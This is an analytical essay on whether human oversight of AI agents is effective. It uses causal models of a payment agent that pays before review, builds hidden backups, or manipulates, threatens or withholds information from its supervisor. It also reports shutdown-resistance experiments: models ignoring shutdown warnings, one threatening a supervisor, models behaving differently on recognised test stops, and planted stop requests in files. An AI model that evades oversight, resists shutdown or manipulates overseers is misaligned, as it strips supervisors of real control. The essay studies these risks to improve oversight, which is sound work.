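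Sterz and colleagues, writing about the nearly final text in 2024, read these two powers as requiring causal power and self-control. The powers protect against the three ways of making a decision idle to different extents. If the agent pays early, the supervisor can reverse the payment as long as the bank can still recall it. If the agent equalises her options, she can choose not to use the system, refuse both of its plans and handle the invoice herself. The powers protect less well against a backup, because she can override the order and halt the system while a standing instruction at the bank still pays. On a literal reading, the agent has allowed her both powers, but a court could still find that she had not been able to oversee it effectively, since the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks.

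Baum and Laux think the word "effectively" makes Article 14 potentially stronger than Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". On its most natural reading, it requires a gate, and a person who approves everything unread would satisfy it on paper. They argue that Article 14 requires a switch that somebody is prepared and able to use. Article 14 also contains one gate, for certain systems that identify people remotely by biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

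These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new schedule covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 14 is in Section 2. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The amending law cites late technical standards as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Sterz and colleagues expected such standards, and eventually the courts, to settle what counts as effective oversight, including how reliably an override has to work.

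## Does removing a decision's effect differ from manipulating the choice?

Manipulation influences which option a supervisor picks, whereas a backup that undoes her stops removes the effect of her decision. The two act on different parts of the causal model, and a test for one can miss the other completely. Manipulation can cost a company as much money as the backup, because even an override that works every time gives no protection if the agent can talk the supervisor out of using it.

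### Two tests on different arrows

Let D1 be what the agent does before the supervisor decides. It might show her a plain copy of the invoice (d), or a copy with a false note saying that the finance director has already checked it (d′). An auditor can measure her decision's effect as before, by subtracting the probability of payment under do(H=0) from the probability under do(H=1). The note's influence on her choice is a separate quantity:

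influence on the choice = P(H=1 | do(D1=d′)) − P(H=1 | do(D1=d))

Setting H from outside deletes every arrow into H, including the one from D1. So if the false note does nothing except sway her, her decision has the same effect with the note as without it. To measure the note's influence on her, the auditor records only what she chooses. Her choice comes before the payment, so an early payment or a backup that she doesn't know about can't change the result.

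In the earlier example, she approves 2 of the 20 faulty invoices when she sees them as they are. Suppose the false note leads her to approve 18.

| | Her decision takes effect | The agent has already paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain copy** | She approves 2, and 2 get paid | She approves 2, and all 20 get paid |
| **False note** | She approves 18, and 18 get paid | She approves 18, and all 20 get paid |

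The effect of her decision is 1 throughout the left column and 0 throughout the right. The note's influence on her choice is 0.8 in both columns. If the note affects payments only through her choice, its effect on the share of faulty invoices paid is the product of the two numbers. That is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, or 16 extra payments, if her decision affects payment, and 0.8 × 0 = 0 if it doesn't.

An agent that wants the payments made therefore needs only one of the two methods, persuading her or using a backup. It doesn't need a backup if she already approves everything, and once it has paid through the backup, it has no reason to persuade her, except perhaps to keep her from asking where the money went. A company that blocks one method and then finds no sign of it has learned little about whether the agent is using the other.

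The plain copy also influences her, as it should, so an arrow from D1 to H doesn't by itself show that an agent has done anything wrong. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation draw on four things: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, whether the person is unaware of it, and whether it harms them. There is no agreement on which combination of these counts as manipulation.

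Vigilance is a narrower test. An agent fails it if it leaves the person silent when she should ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent could pass this test while manipulating people. For example, it could cure cancer but also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would still let it run because the good outweighs the harm. It could even manipulate the person into being vigilant.

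### An agent that lobbies and obeys

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated an agent that respects a stop button but works to delay when people press it. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It gets 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. It always gets 1 point for an electric car. If the agent doesn't interfere, people finish deliberating and press the button at the end of step 6. In any step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

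The agent always switches to electric cars once people press the button, but whenever it has any power to lobby, it lobbies to delay the press. Nine petrol cars earn 18 points and ten electric cars earn 10, so a step spent lobbying is worthwhile if it keeps petrol production going. When each lobbying step delayed the press by one step, the agent lobbied in 19 of the 25 steps, and people pressed the button only after the last of those 19. When each lobbying step delayed the press by five steps, four were enough to delay it past the end of the run.

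The agent's lobbying depends on the rewards, not on the button itself. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 points, the lobbying stopped, and at 2.5 or 3 points the agent lobbied for an earlier press. The simulations show what these rewards favour in a toy world where the agent has perfect foresight, so they aren't evidence of how often real systems behave this way.

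Lobbying that delays the press until after the last step looks like acting first, because a press that late stops nothing. To distinguish the two, the model needs a separate decision for each step. A press at step 7 would have ended petrol production from step 8, so the decision at step 7 kept its full effect, and lobbying changed what was decided. An auditor who tested only the press that actually happened would find it causally idle and miss the lobbying.

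### An agent that doesn't care whether the request comes

One remedy for lobbying is to compensate the agent for whatever it loses by being stopped, so that it gains nothing by avoiding a stop. In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, such an "indifferent" agent still manipulates people.

Half the people in the example want the agent to shut down and half don't. If it leaves them alone, they ask for shutdown exactly when they want it, but if it manipulates them, some who want it to shut down don't ask. The agent chooses its first action as if no shutdown request could come, and manipulation earns it more in that case, so it manipulates. It then shuts down whenever people ask and keeps running when they don't.

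Anyone who wanted the agent to stop but stayed silent gets −4. The average over everybody is −¼, which is worse than shutting the agent down. This would happen if, for example, half of all people wanted a shutdown and manipulation silenced half of them. The silenced quarter would contribute −1 to the average, and everyone else would have to contribute +¾.

This agent is fully obedient and has no incentive to influence the request. Indifference deletes the arrow from D1 to H in the agent's planning, much as do(H=h) deletes it in an auditor's test, but D1 still affects H in the world. Holtman's first agent lobbies because it loses points when the button is pressed, and compensation would remove that motive. The agent in Example 25 spoils the request as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and compensation gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

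### Threats

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an agent is about to make a fraudulent payment of $8,000, and it tells the supervisor that if she shuts it down, the company's customer list will leak and cost the company $50,000. She lets it continue. Shutting it down would still have prevented the payment, so her decision is not idle. The threat influences her choice through the arrow from D1 to H.

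A real threat also adds a causal arrow from her decision to the leak. The agent has changed the consequences of one of her options to change which one she picks. The two categories are still distinct for the payment, because her decision still has its full effect on whether the money leaves. If anything, she now has more influence over what happens to the company than before, though she would rather not have it.

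Under Carey and Everitt's conditions, bluffs and real threats have different results, because vigilance depends on what the agent would actually do, whatever the supervisor believes. If the agent is bluffing, shutting it down would have saved $8,000 at no cost, so the supervisor's silence is a failure of vigilance. If a shutdown would really lead to the leak, letting the payment go through is cheaper, and she is vigilant. The agent then fails the caution condition, like the agent that made itself indispensable, because shutting it down would leave the company $50,000 worse off.

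Whether an open threat counts as manipulation depends partly on how the word is defined. Carroll and colleagues cite work that distinguishes manipulation from coercion and persuasion by whether the influence is hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation even though they needn't be hidden. Under either definition, the agent has influenced her choice.

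### Withheld information

Now suppose the agent blanks out the details, so that the 80 sound invoices and the 20 faulty ones look alike. Each sound payment still gains $100 and each faulty one still loses $8,000, so approving everything loses $152,000. The best she can do is stop everything and earn $0.

The agent has removed the arrow from the quality of the invoice, Q, to H. Her degree of influence is still 1, because each payment depends on her answer as much as before, but she can no longer use that influence well. This is a change to the choice, and a test that sets H to "approve" or "stop" for every invoice would miss it.

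An agent that hides what the options do, like the one that tosses a coin out of her sight, is harder to classify. Her lack of information and her decision's lack of effect are the same fact, and whether to call her decision idle depends on whether the auditor counts the coin among the things she could have known.

### A false belief that the decision still works

An agent might pay an invoice before its supervisor reviews it and leave the payment marked "pending" on her screen. The early payment removes the effect of her decision, but the false display may not influence the decision itself, since she would reject a faulty invoice whether the screen showed the payment as pending or paid.

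The false display does influence a different decision, whether to phone the bank while it can still recall the money. The agent has made her review idle and manipulated her choice about the phone call. The two categories are clearly distinct if the model includes both decisions. In a model that contains only the review, the false display would appear to do no harm.

### A supervisor who gives up

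She may instead find out that her stops don't work. Reading invoices takes time and changes nothing, so she starts approving them unread. The arrow from Q to H is now gone too, although the agent never tried to persuade her of anything.

Only a model of a series of invoices can represent this, because her decision on each invoice comes before its payment. When she decides today, she knows what happened to yesterday's payment, so making yesterday's decision idle has influenced today's.

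The tests still measure different things. If engineers repair only the effect, by disabling the backup, her degree of influence returns to 1, but she goes on approving all 100 invoices, including the 18 faulty ones she used to catch. Somebody also has to show her that her stops work again.

### Does it matter what the agent was trying to do?

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues wrote that a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction, "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers" (quoted in Carey and Everitt). Thornley's conditions also concern what an agent tries to do, as do Thorstad's in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thorstad drops Thornley's rule against trying to cause a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down.

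Carey and Everitt define their own conditions using only the agent's policy and its results. They see this as an advantage, because a tester needs no access to the agent's internals and doesn't have to assume that the agent maximises anything.

Intent is much harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner under which an agent intends an action, roughly, if it performs the action, had an alternative, and expected, given its beliefs about the world, that no alternative would serve its goals better. A tester often can't determine a language model's goals or beliefs. Example 25 is also a problem for anyone who treats intent as essential, since the agent does not aim to influence the request and people still fail to make it.

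Behaviour alone can also mislead because a confused model can look like a determined one. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept working despite a shutdown warning 88% to 95% of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. That suggests unclear instructions explained at least some of the resistance, and a company would respond differently to confusion than to determination.

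Carroll and colleagues suggest a way to get evidence about an agent's intent from its behaviour alone. The tester changes how the agent's actions affect the person and checks whether the agent adapts to keep its influence. The same test works for idle decisions. Suppose an agent pays at nine, before a noon review, and the company moves the review to eight. If the agent pays at nine because the bank opens then, it will keep doing so, and the supervisor's stops will start to work. If it was avoiding the review, it may start paying at seven. The test works only if the agent knows about the new schedule and can change its plans.

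When a reviewer's decisions are idle by accident, she lacks control just as much as if the agent had made them idle on purpose. A fraudulent payment that she can't stop costs $8,000 whether the agent meant to get past her or just ran quickly. Intent is therefore a poor test of whether she has control now, but it helps predict how long a repair will last, because an agent that is trying to avoid review may find another way to do it.

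European law mixes the two approaches. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. "Purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent, although "or the effect" suggests it doesn't. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate.

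### Why the remedies differ

Engineers can restore a decision's effect by changing what happens after it, for instance by holding the payment or disabling the backup. To protect the choice itself, they have to change what reaches the supervisor beforehand. Carey and Everitt suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, agents trained to explain the consequences of what they propose, and tools that detect lying by examining a model's internals. None of these would recover the payment that went out at nine, and even a stop button that always works doesn't help a supervisor who believes a forged invoice.

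*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds this distinction into an agent's goals. The agent has five separate scores, and the safety scores take priority over the score for its ordinary task. One safety score protects the decision's effect by penalising any change in the probability that the off switch will work. Another protects the choice by giving +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.

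By that formula, an agent that tells the human nothing also scores +1. The score rules out the false note on the invoice but allows the agent to leave out the details she needs. Nayebi's proof that the human benefits on average doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the human is vigilant.

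## Does an unused backup take control away?

Suppose the supervisor approves a sound invoice, the agent sends the order, and the supplier gets the money. The agent had also set up a backup that would have paid if she had refused, but it never ran. Her decision was causally idle because the supplier would have been paid either way. Yet everything from her approval to the transfer happened just as it would have without the backup.

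People who think she kept control can point out that she approved and the payment followed, while those who think she lost it can point to what would have happened if she had refused. Philosophers have debated the same question in work on causation, moral responsibility and political freedom.

### Did her approval cause the payment?

Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, A caused B if B wouldn't have happened without A. Her approval fails this test because the backup would have paid. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example to show why the test isn't enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it otherwise, but we still want to call Suzy's throw the cause.

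Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. It is a standard test for definitions of causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) rejects one definition because it fails in cases of preemption.

In his 1973 account, which influenced most later ones, the philosopher David Lewis held that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before. The order depended on the supervisor's approval. The payment depended on the order, since a backup that responds only to a refusal would have stayed dormant if the order had failed at the bank. By this account, her approval caused the payment. But a backup that checks whether the supplier has the money would have made up for a failed order too, so the payment would not have depended on the order. The chain breaks in the same way in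 the bottle example, because Billy's rock would have hit the bottle if Suzy's had missed.

Halpern's definition, which modifies one he published with Judea Pearl in 2001, handles both kinds of backup. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

- X = x and the outcome both happened
- for some set of other variables W, changing X while freezing W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome
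- X = x contains nothing superfluous, which matters only when X combines several events.

W can be empty, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. In the bottle example, W is whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, which it didn't. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break.

Let Y = 1 if the payment is made, H = 1 if the supervisor approves it, and B = 1 if the backup acts. Then Y = H or B, where B = 1 only if H = 0. The supervisor approved, so H = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1. If we hold B at 0 and change H to 0, the money stays in the account, so her approval is an actual cause of the payment.

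Now suppose she refuses, so that H = 0, B = 1 and Y = 1. Changing H to 1 leaves Y at 1 whether or not we freeze B, so her refusal didn't cause the payment. The backup caused it. In this model her decision is idle whether she approves or refuses, and it causes the payment only when she agrees with the agent.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) shows that, under this definition, a group's choice is an actual cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. The supervisor could therefore have prevented the payment if the backup had stayed dormant, as it actually did, but not if the backup had followed its rule for refusals.

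### The same test on two payment plans

Suppose an agent offers to pay $8,000 today (H = 1) or in two halves on Friday (H = 0), and the supervisor picks today. If the model has one variable for the plan the agent carries out, her choice doesn't cause the money to leave by the end of the week. Both plans pay by then, so switching her choice makes no difference, whether the plan changes with it or is held fixed.

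A modeller could instead use one variable for a payment today, T = H, and another for a payment on Friday, F = 1 − H, so that Y = T or F. In the actual case, F = 0. If we hold F at 0 and change her choice to Friday, no payment goes out, so her choice is now an actual cause. These are the backup's equations with F in place of B, apart from the extra variable T.

The example has the same structure as a railway puzzle. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. By Halpern's definition, the flip doesn't cause the arrival if the model has one variable for the track, but it does if "went left" and "went right" are separate variables. If the variables instead record whether each track is blocked, the flip is a cause under his two earlier definitions but not under the modified one.

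Other definitions don't settle the question. The switch is never a cause under the definition in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024), even when the model allows for breakdowns. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) lists six earlier works that discuss the puzzle, and argues that their solutions don't usually adapt well when someone adds detail to the story.

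The table applies Halpern's modified definition to the payment cases.

| Case | Variables between H and Y | Her choice | What to freeze | Did her choice cause the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | The backup | Approve | Backup dormant | Yes |
| Backup | The backup | Refuse | Nothing works | No |
| Backup triggered by a refusal | The backup and the original order | Refuse | Original order unsent | Yes |
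| Two payment plans | The plan | Today | Nothing works | No |
| Two payment plans | A payment today and a payment on Friday | Today | No payment on Friday | Yes |
| Two payment plans | A payment today and a payment on Friday | Friday | No payment today | Yes |

In the third row, giving the order its own variable is enough to reverse the verdict on her refusal. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to this kind of result in the railway case, where the switch counts as a cause of the arrival whichever way it points. A factor that causes the same outcome at every setting doesn't seem to make a difference to that outcome.

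Halpern proposes ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. It would be abnormal for a train not to take the left track when the switch points left, so the flip no longer counts as a cause. But the supervisor's approval may also no longer count as a cause, because that verdict depended on imagining that she refused and a reliable backup did nothing. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions can avoid this problem because they let us imagine that the agent never arranged the backup, which is a normal situation. Whether the approval counts as a cause then depends on which version of the definition we use and what we judge to be normal.

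Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, only that it is useful. He and Pearl write in *Causes and Explanations* that it is "up to a modeler to defend her choice of model".

That makes actual causation a weak basis for a rule about oversight. If a company required the supervisor's decision to be an actual cause of every payment, an agent with a hidden backup could comply whenever she approved, and whether an agent with two payment plans complied would depend on how an engineer drew the diagram. The degree of influence is 0 in every row of the table, and adding variables between her decision and the payment can't change it as long as each choice still leads to the same result. Actual causation is more useful to an investigator who wants to know which instruction caused the payment on a particular day.

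### Being responsible without an alternative

Even if the approval caused the payment, the supervisor could not have kept the money in the account. Many philosophers have held that people aren't morally responsible for an act they could not have avoided. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues that this principle is false.

In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make him do it, perhaps by threatening him, hypnotizing him or manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's plan made it impossible for Jones to do otherwise, but it played no part in what he did. Frankfurt adds that a machine or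 natural forces could take Black's place.

By this reasoning, a backup she knew nothing about doesn't excuse a supervisor who carelessly approves a forged invoice. Frankfurt does excuse people who act *only* because they couldn't have done otherwise. That could excuse a supervisor who approves everything only because she has discovered that her stops never work.

Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, replies that such examples are incoherent. They need a mechanism that could cause a person to perform an action he can't avoid, which she argues is inconsistent with what it means to act. This objection may apply to Black, who stands ready to manipulate Jones's decision, but it doesn't apply to the payment backup, which lets the supervisor refuse and then pays anyway.

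A more serious difficulty is that responsibility may not require control. John Martin Fischer shows in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) how someone can agree with Frankfurt on this point. Jones's case might then show that people can be responsible without control, and it would give no reason to think that the supervisor still has control.

### Guidance control and regulative control

Fischer later argued that responsibility does require control, but of a kind that people in Frankfurt's examples still have. *Precis of My Way* (2010) describes a driver who steers a car to the right in the normal way. Unknown to the driver, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. Fischer says the driver has "guidance control", because he actually guides the car to the right. He lacks "regulative control", the power to make it go another way.

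An unused backup seems to leave the supervisor in this driver's position. Fischer's test for guidance control of a consequence, in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), is much like freezing the backup. It keeps the actual process and rules out any event that didn't happen but would have triggered another route to the same result. The person has guidance control if a different action would then have led to a different result and the way she chose her action was suitably responsive to reasons. If the backup stays dormant, a refusal keeps the money in the account. So a supervisor who approves after reading the invoice has guidance control of the payment.

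The test has a different result for an agent that pays before the review. The early payment actually happened, so the test keeps it in the comparison, and her refusal at noon has no effect.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, contrast two cases. In the first, which resembles a backup, Sam shoots a mayor for his own reasons, but a device in his brain would have made him do it if he had wavered. They hold Sam responsible for the fact that the mayor is shot. In the second, which resembles a set of equalised options, a missile is heading for Washington, and Joan can deflect it to a less populous part of the city but can't make it miss the city. They hold her responsible for which part it hits, but not for the fact that it hits Washington.

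A choice between two payment plans resembles Joan's, except that her missile was already in the air, whereas no payment is under way when the supervisor picks a plan. If the Friday payment counts as a separate event that didn't happen, Fischer's test excludes it, and the supervisor has guidance control. If the payment is part of the option she turned down, the test includes it, and she has no guidance control. Fischer accepts that his notion of a triggering event is "fuzzy around the edges", and the railway switch raises the same difficulty.

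Peter van Inwagen, whose view Fischer and Ravizza oppose, holds that people aren't responsible for a state of affairs they couldn't have prevented. The supervisor could have prevented this particular transfer by refusing it, but a different transfer would then have paid the supplier. So she couldn't have prevented the supplier from getting paid, which is the outcome a company worried about fraud cares about.

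Guidance control of the payment also isn't enough for oversight, as one of Fischer's examples of failing to act suggests. John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to help, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. In Fischer's view, this is because John lacked guidance control of the failure, not because he had no alternative. The sharks, like the unused backup, never intervene. A supervisor who approves a forged invoice resembles Sam because she brings about the payment, but she also resembles John because she fails to prevent it. She may have to answer for approving the invoice, but she never had the power to prevent fraud, which is what the company needed her to do.

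### A power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having doors open. Locking a door makes a person less free even if she would never have gone through it. If it didn't, she could become free just by no longer wanting to use the locked doors. On this view, the backup has already taken something from the supervisor, because she can no longer keep the money in the account.

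In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. His standard example is a slave who may do as he pleases every day, but only because his kindly master allows it. In later work, Pettit builds on Berlin to argue that if people can't make themselves free by adapting their wishes to a locked door, they can't do it by staying on good terms with a doorkeeper either.

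Pettit's view also applies to an agent that has no backup. Suppose an agent obeys every stop but could set up a backup in seconds if it wanted a payment badly enough. Causal idleness depends on the policy the agent actually follows, and under that policy the supervisor's decision has its full effect, with a degree of influence of 1. Pettit would still say that she depends on the agent's goodwill, because his kind of domination depends on the policies the agent could adopt.

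Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the loss of freedom depends on how likely the interference is. If the agent has a 1% chance of setting up a reliable backup, the supervisor's influence falls only to 0.99, and it seems extreme to say that she has lost her freedom. Pettit can answer that the low probability is no comfort if it depends entirely on what the agent happens to want. This dispute concerns a backup that might exist. Once a reliable one is in place, it would override every refusal, so Carter and Kramer can agree with Pettit that the supervisor has lost an option.

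It is less clear that a software agent can dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. He reserves the term for the power of one will over another, so a rockfall that blocks a road limits a traveller's options without dominating her. If a payment agent has no will of the relevant kind, only the people who control it could dominate the supervisor, though her refusal would still fail.

### Backups that people want

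Pettit doesn't object to every power to override a choice. In one of his examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only with a day's notice. If he asks for it tonight, the friend refuses. The request has no effect tonight, but the friend doesn't dominate him, because the refusal follows the man's own instructions.

Many safety devices also make a person's decision idle. Kerkhove and colleagues model a car in which a driving assistant brakes when a sensor detects an obstacle, and a collision happens only if neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. When the sensor works, the driver's decision is idle because there is no collision whether or not he brakes. Few drivers would want the assistant removed for that reason.

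Some common arrangements differ in who set them up, who knows about them and who can remove them. The entries describe typical cases.

| Arrangement | What it overrides | Who set it up | Does the person know? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's secret backup | A refusal to pay | The agent | No | Nobody, until someone finds it |
| Rule that wages go out on time | A refusal to pay wages | The company | Yes | The company |
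| Interlock on a factory press | A command to run with the guard open | The manufacturer | Yes | Authorised maintenance staff |
| Automatic braking | A failure to brake | The manufacturer | Usually | Sometimes the driver |
| Two-person rule for payments | One person's approval | The company | Yes | The company |

The wages rule can have the same equation as the agent's secret backup, Y = H or B, so no experiment on the supervisor's decision could tell them apart. The difference is that the company decided one supervisor shouldn't be able to stop a colleague's wages. Who authorised the backup matters more than who set it up, because an agent might write the wages rule on the company's instructions, and a dishonest employee might install a secret backup.

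Disclosure helps the supervisor use any other powers she has. If she knows that her stop won't hold, she can phone the bank. Driving schools follow a similar practice in cars with a second set of pedals for the instructor. According to SmartDriving's *Dual-controls*, an instructor who uses any control must tell the learner why. But disclosure doesn't make an idle decision effective. If an agent announced that it would make a payment whether or not the supervisor approved, her refusal would still have no effect.

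Being able to remove the backup does more. Let R = 1 if someone has switched it off. Then

Y = H or (B and not R),

and a refusal together with a removal keeps the money in the account. The decision to remove it has to work as well, and it won't if the agent simply builds another backup.

The person whose decisions a backup limits isn't always the right person to remove it. A worker in a hurry might disable the interlock on a press, so his employer has good reason to keep that power from him. The driver in Kerkhove and colleagues' example can supposedly take full control at any time, but their equations have no variable for doing so, which is partly why his decision looks idle in the model.

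Whether a backup takes control away also depends on which choices it covers. An interlock can stop a press from running but doesn't prevent anyone from switching it off. A two-person rule lets either person block a payment. If the supervisor's colleague approves 90% of payments independently of her, her degree of influence is 0.9, but her refusal always blocks the payment. Both arrangements leave each person able to bring about the safer outcome alone, while the agent's secret backup takes that ability away. Which outcome is safer depends on the case. The wages rule overrides a refusal because the harm comes from leaving people unpaid.

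A backup permitted for one purpose can also act outside that purpose. Suppose a company openly tells its agent to retry payments that fail in a bank outage. If the agent retries every payment until the supplier has the money, it also undoes the supervisor's stops, which nobody asked it to do. The company can prevent this and keep the protection against outages by having the agent check before each retry whether the supervisor has stopped the payment.

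## Do present AI agents do this?

The payment agent and its backup are hypothetical. To show that a real agent has made a person's decision idle, an investigator needs a decision that someone had made or still had to make, an outcome, and evidence that the outcome would have been the same if the person had decided otherwise. Incident reports usually contain the decision and the outcome. The evidence is harder to get, because investigators can't observe what would have happened if the person had decided differently.

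Sometimes the order of events shows that a human decision had no effect. If an agent permanently deletes a database at nine and the owner refuses permission at noon, the database is gone whatever the owner says. If the agent deletes it after a refusal, the record shows that one refusal failed, but not how often others would. If an agent has prepared a way around a refusal but hasn't used it, outcomes won't reveal it. Finding it takes an experiment or a look at what the agent has set up.

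### Randomised stop orders

A company could test its own agent by entering decisions at random. Suppose a second person has checked 600 invoices and found them valid. The company randomly selects 300 to stop and approves the rest. Apart from the decision, the two groups differ only by chance, so the difference in how many payments go out estimates the decision's effect. The company needs the approvals because an agent that never pays anyone would pass a test made up only of stops. It also has to check the bank account some weeks later, since the agent's reply wouldn't reveal an early payment or a backup.

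Suppose all 300 stops hold. If each stop fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. After n clean trials this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. A company that stops 2,000 payments a year could see no failures in 300 trials and still have about 20 real stops fail each year.

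The calculation also assumes that the agent treats a test stop like a real one. Suppose it ignores one real stop in ten, but recognises 99% of test stops and obeys all of those. It treats the other 1% as real, so it ignores 10% × 1% = 0.1% of test stops. The company then has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials, even though 10% of real stops fail. Random timing makes a test harder to predict, but the test stop also has to arrive through the same channel as a real one and look the same.

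### Shutdown tests of language models

Researchers have run tests of this kind on language models, mostly using shutdown requests. In the experiment mentioned earlier, already public in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models asked for it anyway about nine times in ten. According to Thorstad, an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

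If a model always carries on when nobody stops it, the influence of a stop is one minus the resistance rate. That gives 0.28 at 72% resistance and 0.98 at 2%. A stop can therefore have little influence on a model or be nearly decisive, depending on how clearly it is worded. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from one model.

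This was open disobedience, because the models had received the warning before they carried on. In another 2025 experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 tried manipulation. It learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it used a threat to try to get the shutdown cancelled, though the supervisor could still have gone ahead.

The largest of these tests is the more recent *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). It takes the record of a software task under way, inserts a shutdown request at a random point, and notes what the model does next. Because the request arrives regardless of what the agent has done so far, the test comes close to the intervention do(H=0). The 63,000 trials combine seven models, six kinds of request, and ten positions in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions. The models could use a tool to check whether the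 request came from an authorised operator.

Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, which contains recorded sessions between real developers and coding agents, the rate was 1.4%. Refusing, postponing and simply carrying on all count as non-compliance.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version without the tool for checking requests. In another test, they planted false stop requests in files and other data that the agent reads during a task. The agent should ignore these requests and carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

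| Model | Didn't comply, with the checking tool | Didn't comply, without it | Planted requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the tool for checking who sent a request, the models that ignored genuine requests most often also resisted most false ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly everyone. An agent that stops for anybody who can put text in a file isn't under its supervisor's control either. So some apparent disobedience is doubt about who is asking, and a company can reduce it by giving the agent a way to check.

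Doubt about the request doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed the request. The models' stated reasons were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Some failures look like clumsiness, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on these sessions, the model agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing.

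Four of the seven models had no failures on the developer sessions, in 3,000 trials each. The rule of thumb would put their failure rates below 0.1%, but it assumes independent trials, and these trials came from only 50 sessions. If a model that fails in a session tends to fail throughout it, the evidence is closer to 50 trials without a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

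Biyani and colleagues checked how recognisable the tests were by having two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for the developer sessions. Transcripts of real use from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the two judge models rated the tests built on developer sessions as no more artificial than real use. The models under test may still detect cues that the judges missed.

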